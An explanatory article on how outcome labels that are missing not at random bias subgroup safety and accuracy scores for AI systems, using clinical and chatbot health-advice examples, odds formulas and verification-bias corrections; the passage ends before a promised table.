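# Subgroup safety scores when outcome labels are missing not at random

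## Subgroup scores and the labels they depend on

A subgroup score measures how an AI system performs for one group of people, such as how often it gives women harmful advice or how many cancers it misses in patients over 70. Auditors compute these scores to find out whether a system that looks safe on average is also safe for each group it serves. Every subgroup score depends on labels, which are the recorded outcomes of individual cases, such as a laboratory result, a rater's judgement or the person's own report. Many cases are never labelled. A score computed from the labelled cases describes the whole group only if those cases resemble the rest. Often they don't, because the factors that make harm likely also tend to prompt someone to check for it. Statisticians call this informative missingness. They have had a general theory of missing data for fifty years and have tested it extensively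 on medical records.

For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found 15,555 conversations about health. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as an AI judge (a language model that labels another model's outputs) to score ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 7, and counted a conversation as high-risk if its worst answer scored 3 or below. In Nigeria, 27.7% of women's health conversations were high-risk, compared with 10.0% of men's. They did not detect a gap between the sexes in the other three countries.

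On this first pass, the judge saw only the last few turns of the conversation. A second pass added a profile of the user built from earlier conversations, so advice to fast would score worse if the user had once mentioned an ulcer. The second score better reflects the risk to the particular user, but it exists only where the user had already revealed something lasting about their health or circumstances. In Nigeria, that was 566 of 2,976 health conversations, or 19%. The first pass had rated 38.3% of those 566 high-risk, compared with 20.6% of all Nigerian health conversations. These figures imply that a conversation rated high-risk on the first pass had about a 35% chance of getting a second score, compared with about 15% for one rated low-risk. With the profile, the judge rated 51.8% of the 566 high-risk. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella warn that this rate does not extend to the other conversations.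 Estimating the gap between Nigerian women and men on the second score would therefore require an assumption about the 81% of conversations that never received one.

### Notation and two kinds of score

Five symbols are enough to state the problem.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the ChatGPT case |
|---|---|---|
| A | Group of the person the system serves | Woman or man |
| X | Covariates: other facts on record for every case | Country, age, topic, model version |
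| Y | True outcome, with 1 for harm | Whether the advice was unsafe for this user |
| R | Label indicator: 1 if the case has a label, 0 if not | Whether a second score exists |
| Ŷ | Output of a model that predicts Y | The first-pass verdict, read as a prediction |

In clinical examples, Y = 1 usually means that the patient has the disease, but for chatbots somebody has to decide what counts as harm. The fifteen physicians in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) called an answer unsafe if any part of it could harm a patient who acted on it, for example by suggesting salty broth for a sick week-old baby.

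The first kind of score is a system's harm rate, P(Y = 1 | A = a), the share of group a's cases that end in harm. The data directly provide P(Y = 1 | R = 1, A = a), the same share among labelled cases. Label coverage, P(R = 1 | A = a), is the fraction of the group's cases that have labels, and it varies a great deal between studies. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), a physician watched all 100 patient conversations, so coverage was complete. No physician had to stop a conversation. The study did not test emergencies, because no patient needed emergency care. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes an AI that prescribes acne treatments under a plan that reduces coverage over time. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after the fact up to the 500th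 patient, and then check a weekly sample.

The second kind of score is the accuracy of a classifier, a model whose output is itself a yes-or-no verdict about Y. Three measures matter here, each computed within a group:

- Sensitivity, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a), is the share of true positives that the classifier flags. One minus sensitivity is the false negative rate.
- Specificity, P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 0, A = a), is the share of true negatives that it leaves alone.
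- Positive predictive value, P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a), is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive.

Suppose a safety filter has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in two groups of 1,000 conversations. If 100 conversations in the first group are harmful, the filter flags 80 of them and 90 harmless ones, so its positive predictive value is 47%. If 200 are harmful in the second group, it flags 160 of them and 80 harmless ones, for a value of 67%. The positive predictive values differ by 20 points because harmful conversations are more common in the second group.

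The measures also need different labels. Positive predictive value needs Y only for flagged cases, whereas sensitivity needs it for the harmful cases that the classifier missed, which nobody had a reason to check. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had this problem when they checked their judge. One of them read 128 conversations that the judge had rated high-risk and found a concrete failure in every one, which suggests that the judge's positive predictive value is high. They concede that the check doesn't cover risky answers the judge passed, but argue that such misses would only make their estimates conservative. That is true of each rate on its own but not of the gap between women and men, which misses could widen or narrow depending on whose conversations they fall in.

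### Three kinds of missingness

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst may ignore the process that left some values missing. Statisticians' current three-way classification of missing data grew out of that paper. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, point out that the paper does not use the phrase "missing completely at random".

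Labels are missing completely at random (MCAR) when every case has the same chance of being labeled: P(R = 1 | Y, X, A) = P(R = 1). *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* gives the clinical example of a dropped test tube. In an AI example from *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), the Nairobi clinic chain Penda Health audited an early version of its AI assistant for clinicians on 100 randomly selected cases. Random selection gives cases from every group the same chance of being audited, but a group with a tenth of the patients would contribute only about ten cases.

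Labels are missing at random (MAR) when the chance of a label may depend on the recorded data but, given those data, does not depend on the outcome: P(R = 1 | Y, X, A) = P(R = 1 | X, A). The name often misleads people, so *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* (Bhaskaran and Smeeth, 2014) explains it through a dialogue between a clinician and a statistician. In its example of routine health records, doctors measure blood pressure more often in old people and people with heart disease, who also tend to have higher blood pressure. In the simulated records, 80% of young people without heart disease lack a reading, compared with 10% of elderly people with it. The recorded pressures are therefore too high on average, but among people of the same age and heart health, the missing readings have the same distribution as the recorded ones. In AI, *Labels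 or Preferences?* (2026) describes developers who use features available for every item, including AI models' predictions, to choose which items humans will label. The developers cannot see Y when they choose, so the labels are MAR by construction, as long as the analyst keeps the features that guided the choice.

Labels are missing not at random (MNAR) when the chance of a label depends on Y even after accounting for X and A. In Bhaskaran and Smeeth's example of body mass index, a doctor who sees that a patient is overweight is more likely to weigh them, so two patients with identical records can have different chances of being weighed because their weights differ. Similarly, a health chatbot might get its only labels from a "report a problem" button. A user whose rash got worse after following the advice is more likely to press it than a user of the same age and country who asked the same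 question but whose rash cleared up. If harm increases the chance of pressing the button more for women than for men, the comparison between the sexes is also biased.

The literature uses "missing at random" (MAR) in two senses. Rubin's definition concerned only the pattern of missing values that occurred in the data at hand, while most later authors mean a stronger condition that covers every pattern that could have occurred. Seaman and colleagues call these "realised" and "everywhere" MAR. They describe two statisticians who disagreed in print about whether a data set with nothing missing was MAR. One said it was, and the other said it was not, because the value of a measurement could have affected whether anyone recorded it. Mealli and Rubin (2015), in *Clarifying missing at random and related definitions*, add that neither sense is in general a statement about conditional independence.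 Here, with independent cases and only Y ever missing, the stronger sense does reduce to the equation above.

### What another covariate can change

Whether labels are MAR or MNAR depends on which other variables are recorded. For example, a group might have 1,000 conversations, of which 400 ask about symptoms and 600 ask for general information. If 40% of the symptom conversations and 10% of the others are harmful, the true harm rate is 22%. Reviewers read a random half of the symptom conversations and a random tenth of the rest. They find 86 harmful conversations among the 260 they read, a rate of 33%.

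Whether these labels are MNAR or MAR depends on whether the log records the topic, even though the reviewers' behavior is the same either way. If the topic is missing, the labels are MNAR, because a harmful conversation had a 39% chance of review and a harmless one 22%, and nothing on record accounts for the difference. If the topic is recorded, the labels are MAR, because harmful and harmless conversations had the same chance of review within each group, 50% for symptom conversations and 10% for the rest. Bhaskaran and Smeeth give a similar example, in which a clinician objects that men see doctors less and have higher blood pressure, which would make the readings MNAR. The statistician answers that the database also records sex, so the readings are MAR.

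Even many covariates may not be enough to make values missing at random (MAR). Normally nobody can check, because a check would need the missing values, so Bhaskaran and Smeeth call MAR "a fundamentally untestable assumption". *Testing bias in clinical databases* (Velthove, Leufkens and colleagues, 2010) reports a rare exception from a hospital laboratory in Utrecht. The laboratory's machine measures every type of blood cell whenever a doctor orders a count of any type, and the hospital's database keeps the unrequested results. Neutrophils, a kind of white blood cell, averaged 7.4 billion per litre on admission where doctors had requested the count and 8.3 billion where they had not. This is the opposite of what one would expect if doctors requested counts to look for raised values.

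Velthove and colleagues attribute 83.2% of that difference to cardiovascular disease, but their breakdown shows that adjusting for the diagnosis does not turn MNAR into MAR. Among patients without cardiovascular disease, requested counts and the rest both averaged 8.1. Among patients with it, requested counts averaged 6.3 and the rest 8.7, a wider gap than before the split. On this evidence, the averages were safe to use for patients without the disease and badly off for patients with it, in the same hospital and for the same test. Another covariate, perhaps the type of heart disease, might close the remaining gap.

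### Wrong labels, raters and the people rated

A missing label is a different problem from a wrong label. Where the distinction between recorded and true labels matters, Y* is the recorded value and Y is the true one. Measurement error means that Y* and Y disagree in some labelled cases, and the error is differential when its rate differs between groups. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, study one form of differential error, in which annotators outline structures in images more carefully, or in a different style, for some demographic groups than for others. This can happen even when every image has been outlined.

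Analysts can also turn a missing label into a wrong one when they interpret a record. Grzenda and Widge (2023), in *Electronic health records and stratified psychiatry*, ask whether a missing diagnosis means that the patient has no disorder or went elsewhere for care. A researcher who codes every blank as "healthy" eliminates the missing labels but creates false negatives, concentrated among people who rarely see this provider.

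Each label also involves two roles, the rated person and the rater. The rated person is the one whose case the label describes, and A always refers to that person's group. The rater is the person or system that supplies the label. When physicians grade chatbot answers, their own group membership may affect their grades, but it is a separate variable from A. In a self-report, the same person fills both roles, so the labels mix a group's outcomes with its reporting habits.

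Even the person being rated can be ambiguous. In the ChatGPT study, A is the gender of the user who typed the question, but 11% of Nigerian women's health conversations and 1% of men's concerned a dependent, such as a child. This can explain only part of the Nigerian gap. If all those dependent conversations had been high-risk, about 19% of the women's remaining conversations would still be high-risk, compared with at most 10% of the men's.

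### Why clinical records

Rubin first published his theory outside medicine, in a 1975 research bulletin of the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation. Its consequences became pressing in clinical records because hospitals keep these to treat patients and bill for treatment, and a value is recorded when somebody thought it worth measuring, usually because the patient seemed ill. A test order is therefore itself a sign of illness. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, followed 669,452 patients of two Boston hospitals and found that for 233 of 272 common laboratory tests, the presence of an order was associated with three-year survival, whatever the result. For 118 of the 174 tests on which they compared the two, the timing of the order predicted survival more accurately than the result did.

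Sicker people tend to have more data in their medical records. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) needed a measure of health that gaps in the record would not distort, so they used the grade that anaesthetists give each patient before a procedure, based partly on direct examination. Patients with life-threatening disease had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results in the preceding year as healthy patients of the same age and sex having comparable procedures. A study that includes only patients with enough data will therefore over-represent sicker patients.

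*Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) describes how measurement differs between groups. Some groups have less access to care and so fewer measurements. Some show a disease in ways that testing guidelines miss because the guidelines were based on studies of other people. Clinicians also act on impressions they never write down, such as that a patient looks unwell. In a large set of American intensive-care records, Jeanselme and colleagues found fewer test orders for women, Black patients and publicly insured patients, but they could not tell from the records which of these was responsible.

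Machine-learning researchers later named the same structure selective labels, meaning that outcomes are observed only where an earlier decision allowed it. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the clinical version, verification bias, to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes on diagnostic tests whose accuracy researchers had checked only in patients selected for a definitive examination. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) notes that selective labels are MAR if the earlier decision depended only on observed variables. That condition fails if a doctor orders a test because the patient's skin looks grey and the database doesn't record how the skin looked.

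## When uneven labelling biases a comparison between groups

A doctor who orders tests for patients with grey skin will label sick patients more often than healthy ones. How much this distorts a comparison between two groups depends on each group's response ratio, which is the chance that a harmful case gets labelled divided by the chance that a harmless one does. Coverage, the share of cases with labels, is easier to measure but does not reliably indicate the bias. Two groups can differ tenfold in coverage without biasing the comparison, and two equally safe groups with the same coverage can have very different scores.

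### The odds formula

The result is simplest in terms of odds, the number of harmful cases for each harmless one. A harm rate of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Let p be the true harm rate in group a, and let q be the harmful share of its labelled cases. Labelled harmful cases make up p × P(R = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) of the group, and labelled harmless cases make up (1 − p) × P(R = 1 | Y = 0, A = a). Dividing one by the other gives the odds of harm among labelled cases:

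q / (1 − q) = r × p / (1 − p)

Here r is the response ratio, P(R = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) / P(R = 1 | Y = 0, A = a). In the earlier example of conversations about symptoms and general information, r was 1.75. The odds of harm were therefore 0.49 among the reviewed conversations, compared with 0.28 among all conversations, so a true rate of 22% appeared as 33%.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For two groups:

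observed gap in log odds = true gap in log odds + (log r₁ − log r₂)

Coverage alone does not affect q. If a company doubles every case's chance of a label in one group, the numerator and denominator of r both double, so r and q don't change. This assumes that the analyst excludes unlabelled cases rather than counting them as harmless.

Epidemiologists have long used this result. Jiang and Ding (2016), in *The Directions of Selection Bias*, call it well known and give a short proof that the odds ratio (one group's odds divided by the other's) among selected people equals the true odds ratio multiplied by r₁/r₂. Kundu, Morrison and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for Understanding Selection Bias in Real-World Healthcare Data*, derive the version for logistic regression, which predicts log odds from several variables at once. Selection adds log r to the model's equation. If r is the same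 for everyone, only the intercept is wrong, and the estimated differences between groups are right. Case-control studies rely on this. They recruit most of the sick people and only a few of the healthy ones, so r is very large, but the odds ratio is still correct as long as r is the same for every group being compared.

### Three examples

Each group below has 3,000 cases.

| Example | Group | True harm rate | Chance of a label: harmful, harmless | Response ratio | Harmful labels | Observed harm rate |
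|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven coverage | 1 | 20% | 60%, 60% | 1 | 360 of 1,800 | 20% |
| | 2 | 20% | 6%, 6% | 1 | 36 of 180 | 20% |
| Uneven response | 1 | 20% | 30%, 30% | 1 | 180 of 900 | 20% |
| | 2 | 20% | 16.7%, 33.3% | 0.5 | 100 of 900 | 11.1% |
| Reversal | 1 | 20% | 30%, 30% | 1 | 180 of 900 | 20% |
| | 2 | 30% | 20%, 50% | 0.4 | 180 of 1,230 | 14.6% |

With uneven coverage, the smaller number of labels in group 2 only makes the estimate for that group less precise. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 22% in group 1 and from about 14% to 26% in group 2, and both are centred on the true value.

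With uneven response, coverage is 30% in both groups, so the number of labels doesn't look suspicious. Group 2 still appears almost twice as safe, because its harmful cases are half as likely as its harmless ones to get a label. Collecting more labels in the same way would only narrow the interval around 11.1%. Kundu and colleagues cite this problem as the "curse of large n". In very large medical databases, random error almost vanishes, and analysts can become very confident in a biased estimate.

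In the reversal, the more dangerous group looks safer and has higher coverage (41% against 30%), so an auditor who trusted the better-covered group's score would be misled. Group 2's true odds are 1.71 times group 1's, so the order flips whenever group 2's response ratio is less than 0.58 times group 1's.

The bias can also be small. *Sensitivity analysis of selection bias* compares everyone surveyed with those who agreed to have their answers linked to health insurance records. The odds ratio between smoking and having had a proctoscopy, an examination of the rectum, was 0.69 among everyone surveyed and 0.76 among those who agreed. The two response ratios therefore differed by about 10%.

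If the response ratio is the same in both groups, the odds ratio between them is unbiased, but the gap in percentage points can still be wrong. Suppose harmful cases are three times as likely as harmless ones to get a label in both groups, and the true rates of harm are 20% and 30%. The observed rates are then 43% and 56%, so the odds ratio is still 1.71 but the gap has grown from 10 points to 13. If harm is rare, odds and rates are nearly the same, so the ratio of the two rates stays roughly correct while the difference is inflated about threefold. An auditor who suspects that both groups over-report harm to the same degree should therefore compare odds.

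### How response ratios come to differ

In hospitals, response ratios above 1 are common because doctors order tests when they suspect a problem. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-based Inference in Electronic Health Record (EHR)-linked Biobanks with Clinically Informative Outcomes*, analyse data from All of Us, a large American research programme. In these data, 96% of participants had a white blood cell count, which is part of routine check-ups, but only 26% had a C-reactive protein test, which doctors usually order when they suspect inflammation. This selective ordering, rather than the low coverage itself, biases an average of the C-reactive protein results. It also biases a comparison between groups if doctors suspect inflammation more readily in one group than in another.

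Response ratios can differ even when harm raises the chance of a label by the same amount in each group. Suppose users in group 1 report 10% of harmless answers and 30% of harmful ones, while users in group 2 report 20% and 40%. Harm adds 20 points in both groups, but the response ratios are 3 and 2. If the true harm rate is 20% in both, the observed rates are 43% and 33%, so group 2, which reports more, looks safer. Jiang and Ding prove that if group membership and harm both raise the chance of being labelled, and their effects add on either the probability or the log-odds scale, the odds ratio between group and harm among labelled answers is never higher than the true one. The bias vanishes only when the effects multiply.

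This can be useful when nobody knows the response ratios. Jiang and Ding apply it to a study of sudden infant death syndrome, which found an odds ratio of 1.42 for mothers who reported taking antibiotics in pregnancy. If taking antibiotics and losing a child each made a mother more likely to be in the study, and their combined effect was no larger than their separate effects would predict, the true odds ratio is at least 1.42.

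A third variable can also make the response ratios differ, even if reviewers and users treat both groups alike. Suppose people use a chatbot through an app with a prominent report button or a website where the button is hidden. App users report 20% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones, while website users report 5% of each. If half of group 1 and a tenth of group 2 use the app, and the true harm rate is 20% for both groups on both interfaces, the groups' response ratios are 2.5 and 1.3, and their observed harm rates are 38% and 25%. Kundu and colleagues analyse this structure with causal diagrams and show that it biases the estimated effect of group membership. In this example, an analyst whose log records the interface can compare the groups separately within each interface, and both odds ratios will be correct. The labels are still MNAR, since harm affects reporting on the app, but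 within each interface the response ratio is the same for both groups.

### Which accuracy scores survive

The same reasoning applies to a classifier, except that labelling may depend on the classifier's prediction as well as on the outcome. In the earlier safety filter example, one group had 100 harmful conversations out of 1,000. For that group, the table compares the filter's scores from all the conversations with its scores from two sets of labels.

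| Score | All 1,000 conversations | Labels for half of harmful and a tenth of harmless | Labels for half of flagged and a tenth of unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% (80 of 100) | 80% (40 of 50) | 95% (40 of 42) |
| Specificity | 90% (810 of 900) | 90% (81 of 90) | 64% (81 of 126) |
| Positive predictive value | 47% (80 of 170) | 82% (40 of 49) | 47% (40 of 85) |

When labelling depends only on Y, the labelled harmful conversations are a fair sample of all harmful conversations, and the same is true of the harmless ones. Sensitivity is calculated only from harmful conversations and specificity only from harmless ones, so neither is biased. Positive predictive value is calculated from both, and its odds are off by a factor of r, which is 5 here. When labelling depends only on Ŷ, the labelled conversations are a fair sample of the flagged ones and, separately, of the unflagged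 ones. Positive predictive value is then unbiased, as is its counterpart for unflagged cases, negative predictive value, but sensitivity and specificity are biased. If labelling depends on both Y and Ŷ, all four scores can be biased.

Each score is computed within a group, so it doesn't matter whether the chances of a label differ between groups. If labelling in each group depends only on Y, sensitivity can be validly compared even when the groups have very different response ratios, and so misleading harm rates. If labelling depends on Ŷ, the comparison can be biased. Suppose a filter has a true sensitivity of 80% in two groups. If reviewers read half of the flagged conversations and a tenth of the rest in one group, but half of all conversations in the other, the filter's sensitivity will appear to be 95% in the first group and 80% in the second.

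Labelling that depends only on Y is hard to achieve because harm comes in degrees. A user is more likely to report an answer that recommends a lethal dose than one that recommends a slightly excessive dose, and the filter is also more likely to catch it. The labelled harms are therefore easier to detect than the unlabelled ones, so the labelled sample overstates the filter's sensitivity. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a medical teaching text, similarly warns that studies that recruit sick and healthy people separately tend to pick people whose condition is unusually clear-cut. It adds that these studies cannot show how likely a person with a positive result is to be ill.

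### Verification bias and its correction

In medicine, labelling that depends on the test result causes the verification bias that Begg and Greenes described. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of scans for the spread of oesophageal cancer. A surgeon can biopsy a bright spot on the scan, but has no site to biopsy if the scan shows nothing.

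Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies*, illustrate the problem with 500 imaginary patients screened for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal images, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of these have cancer. Of the 400 with normal images, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of these have cancer. Using only the biopsied patients gives a sensitivity of 91% (50 of 55) and a specificity of 58% (35 of 60).

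The Begg–Greenes correction assumes that, among patients with the same test result, those who had a biopsy and those who did not have the same rate of cancer. Two thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal images had cancer, so about 67 of all 100 patients with abnormal images should have it. One eighth of the biopsied patients with normal images had cancer, so 50 of all 400 patients with normal images should have it. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%, and the corrected specificity is 91%, whereas the uncorrected figures had suggested good sensitivity and mediocre specificity.

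Estimates from real data can shift nearly as much. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, reanalyse the records of 2,688 patients who had a heart scan for coronary artery disease. Only 471 of them had angiography, the invasive test that settles the diagnosis. These were 427 of the 1,423 patients with a positive scan and 44 of the 1,265 with a negative one. Correcting for this uneven verification lowers sensitivity from 97.5% to 81.9% and raises specificity from 14.4% to 59.2%. The positive predictive value stays at 45.7% and the negative predictive value at 88.6%, as they must if only the scan result determined who had angiography.

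The corrected sensitivity depends on very few people. Only 5 of the 44 verified patients with negative scans had the disease, and the correction applies that rate to all 1,265 patients with negative scans, so its 95% interval runs from 68% to 93%. Cronin and Vickers give an example in which finding 2 cancers instead of 5 among the 40 biopsied patients with normal images would raise the corrected sensitivity from 57% to 77%. They also cite a study of a self-administered test for the virus that causes cervical cancer, which reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because none of its verified patients was a false negative. A single false negative would have lowered it to 70%. A subgroup analysis divides these few cases further, so a gap in corrected sensitivity between two groups may depend on one or two people.

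The correction also fails if anything besides the test result influenced who was verified. De Groot and colleagues note that predictive values are then biased as well. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing*, a review of tests for thyroid lumps, found that verification bias was the most common source of bias in the studies it covered. Those studies generally had a confirmed diagnosis only for lumps that surgeons had removed, so they left out patients whose lumps looked harmless enough to watch. According to the review, AI models trained and tested on surgical patients are likely to be less accurate than reported for the patients doctors would actually use them on.

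### Why the labels cannot reveal the bias

Nobody can test MAR from the labels alone, as Bhaskaran and Smeeth point out, and a short calculation proves it. Each group gives only two numbers, its coverage c and the share q of its labelled cases that are harmful. These depend on three unknowns: the true harm rate p, the chance s₁ that a harmful case gets a label, and the chance s₀ that a harmless case gets one.

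p × s₁ = c × q

(1 − p) × s₀ = c × (1 − q)

Choose any p from c × q up to 1 − c × (1 − q). The equations then give s₁ = cq/p and s₀ = c(1 − q)/(1 − p), both of which are valid probabilities, and this choice reproduces the data exactly. Take a group with 30% coverage in which 20% of the labels are harmful:

| True harm rate p | Chance of a label if harmful | Chance of a label if harmless | Response ratio |
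|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 26.7% | 2.25 |
| 20% | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| 40% | 15% | 40% | 0.375 |

The labels are missing at random in the middle row and MNAR in the other two, but all three rows produce the same coverage and the same share of harmful labels. Every other harm rate from 6% to 76% can produce those figures too. The harm rate is therefore not identified, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it. More covariates don't solve the problem, because each combination of covariates adds two observed numbers and three unknowns. An auditor who assumes that both groups have the same response ratio can recover the odds ratio between them, but not either group's harm rate. The auditor can't test that assumption with the labels either.

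Arifin and Yusof also fit the heart-scan data with a model in which the disease itself may affect who has angiography. Under this model, sensitivity falls to 71.2%, the positive predictive value rises from 45.7% to 65.5%, and the estimated share of patients with coronary disease rises from 30% under the Begg–Greenes assumption to 49%. Both models fit the counts of scans and diagnoses equally well, but the odds formula gives a reason to doubt the second. For its predictive value to be right, among patients with a positive scan, those with the disease must have been less than half as likely to have angiography as those without it. Cardiologists are unlikely to choose patients that way, though that judgement relies on knowledge of clinical practice.

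Arifin and Yusof describe Zhou's extension of the correction, which works under MNAR if the analyst knows the response ratio for patients with positive results and for those with negative results. These ratios are usually unknown, so the analyst tries a range of values and reports the resulting range of estimates.

User feedback on AI systems has the same structure. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores as the true quality of each answer. They sorted conversations by topic and fitted several statistical models. Within each topic, many combinations of true quality and response rates fitted the ratings equally well. Every model with only vague assumptions about response rates missed the true average quality by 22 to 33 percentage points.

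### What a gap between groups can mean

Machine-learning researchers call the use of subgroup scores disaggregated evaluation. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) examine this practice when the available cases are a selected part of the population. They ask whether the best possible risk-prediction model for the selected cases would still be right for the whole population.

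Whether uneven labelling biases a comparison between groups depends on what determines who gets labelled. If labelling depends only on the covariates or the group, a model that uses both remains calibrated in every group, so among people with a predicted risk of 50%, half turn out to have the outcome. If labelling depends only on the outcome, the predicted risks are wrong, but a given prediction still corresponds to the same true risk in every group. If labelling depends on both the outcome and the group, the same prediction can correspond to different true risks in different groups.

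Pfohl and colleagues confirmed this pattern in simulations, and the odds formula explains it. When selection depended only on the outcome, the response ratio was 2 in both groups, so a prediction of 50% from a model that knows the person's group corresponds to a true risk of 33% in both. When selection also depended on the group, the response ratios were 0.63 and 0.31, so the same prediction corresponds to true risks of 62% and 76%. An auditor with only the selected cases would find the model perfectly calibrated in both groups. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that disaggregated evaluation may be invalid under selection unless the auditor states and defends an assumption about how selection works.

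They also argue that, even with no selection and a correct label for every case, equal scores are an unreliable sign of fairness, because the best possible score depends on the mix of cases in each group. For example, suppose that in both groups, patients with a certain symptom have a 60% risk of a disease and those without it have a 10% risk. A model estimates these risks exactly and flags everyone with the symptom. If 500 of 1,000 people in group 1 have the symptom, the model catches 300 of 350 cases, a sensitivity of 86%. If 200 of 1,000 people in group 2 have it, the model catches 120 of 200, or 60%. The model applies the same rule to both groups and makes the best use of the information it has. Forcing the two sensitivities to match would mean flagging some low-risk people in group 2 or leaving some high-risk people in group 1 unflagged.

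This argument assumes that fairness requires accurate prediction for each group. Pfohl and colleagues state this assumption openly and do not try to defend it for every use. Where it holds, they recommend reweighting the whole population to match each group's mix of cases, then comparing the group with the reweighted population. In the example, reweighting the population to have the same share of people with the symptom as group 2 brings the population's sensitivity to 60%, so the symptom accounts for the whole gap. In Californian census data, they found that recorded characteristics such as education and occupation explained much of the difference in a model's performance between racial and ethnic groups when it predicted income, but less when it predicted enrolment in public health insurance.

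Explaining the gap does not prove that the model is good. A model that flagged people by some irrelevant trait instead of the symptom could pass the same check, as long as it made the same mistakes for similar people in both groups.

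## Clinical outcomes recorded only for patients who are tested

Hospitals often learn whether a patient had a disease only if a doctor ordered a test for it. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, described the same difficulty in bail decisions, where a court finds out whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases the defendant. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, credits that paper with coining the term "selective labels".

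D'Amour encountered the problem as a graduate student, while advising a company that wanted to know whether machine learning could improve its decisions about very small loans. When the model and a loan officer disagreed, repayment records showed which was right only if the officer had approved the loan, because a refused loan left no repayment record.

An experiment can solve part of this problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), propose randomly choosing the cases in which a human decision-maker sees an AI recommendation. Suppose each arm has 1,000 loan applicants. Officers working alone approve 600, of whom 60 default and 540 repay. Officers with AI advice approve 650, of whom 55 default and 595 repay. A mistake is approving someone who defaults or refusing someone who would have repaid. Nobody knows how many applicants would have repaid,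 but randomisation makes this number, N, about the same in both arms. The officers therefore make 60 + (N − 540) mistakes without advice and 55 + (N − 595) with it. N cancels when we subtract, so the advice prevents about 60 mistakes per 1,000 applicants. The method cannot give an exact score for an AI system working alone, because nobody knows what would have happened with applicants whom the officers refused but the AI would have approved.

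### Counting untested patients as healthy

Researchers who train models on medical records often assume that untested patients were healthy. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, cite examples among models that predict hospital-acquired infections or sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection. Researchers usually justify the assumption by arguing that a model trained only on tested patients might apply only to the small fraction who are tested. Pradhan, Haug and colleagues (2025), in *Potential source of bias in AI models*, describe a similar habit of filling in normal values for laboratory tests that nobody ordered.

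Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, who also propose a way to estimate risk for untested patients, write the assumption as a product. If Y is the true outcome and R shows whether the patient had a test, the recorded outcome is

Y* = Y × R

As noted earlier, this coding turns missing labels into false negatives, which are a form of measurement error. If the test itself is accurate, the recorded label has perfect specificity, and its sensitivity is

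P(Y* = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(R = 1 | Y = 1, A = a)

The recorded label's sensitivity in group a is the testing rate among the group's sick patients, multiplied by the test's own sensitivity if the test misses some cases. For example, if doctors test 90% of sick patients with a test that detects 80% of cases, the label has a sensitivity of 72%.

Coding untested patients as healthy makes a group's measured harm rate depend on the share of its patients who were tested. In the earlier example of uneven coverage, both groups had a true harm rate of 20%, but labels covered 60% of one group and 6% of the other. Excluding the unlabelled cases gave the correct rate for both. Counting them as harmless gives 12% and 1.2%, so one group's measured rate is ten times the other's.

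Excluding untested patients can also mislead. Suppose that two groups of 1,000 patients each have a true disease rate of 10%, so 100 patients in each group are sick. In group 1, doctors test 90 of the sick and 180 of the healthy. In group 2, they wait for stronger signs of illness and test 50 of the sick and 45 of the healthy. Counting untested patients as healthy gives disease rates of 9% for group 1 and 5% for group 2, which makes group 2 look healthier. Excluding them gives 33% and 53%, which makes group 2 look sicker.

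*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) studies training data that include only people selected by a biased decision-maker. In its baseline model, stronger bias against a group makes the trained algorithm favour that group more, an effect the paper calls bias reversal. In the testing example, a model trained only on tested patients would tend to recommend more tests for group 2, because its tested members were so often sick. A model trained on everyone, with untested patients coded as healthy, would tend to recommend fewer tests for group 2.

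### The same model with different scores

Sick patients recorded as healthy also distort the score of a finished model. Suppose two groups each have 100 sick patients and 900 healthy ones, and a model flags 80 of the sick and 90 of the healthy in each group. Its actual positive predictive value is 47% in both. Doctors test 90% of the sick patients in group 1 and 50% in group 2, and the auditor counts untested patients as healthy.

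The table compares two ways this could happen. In the first, testing is unrelated to the model's flag. In the second, doctors test 95% of flagged sick patients and 70% of unflagged sick patients in group 1, and 60% and 10% in group 2. In both cases, doctors test 90% of all sick patients in group 1 and 50% in group 2.

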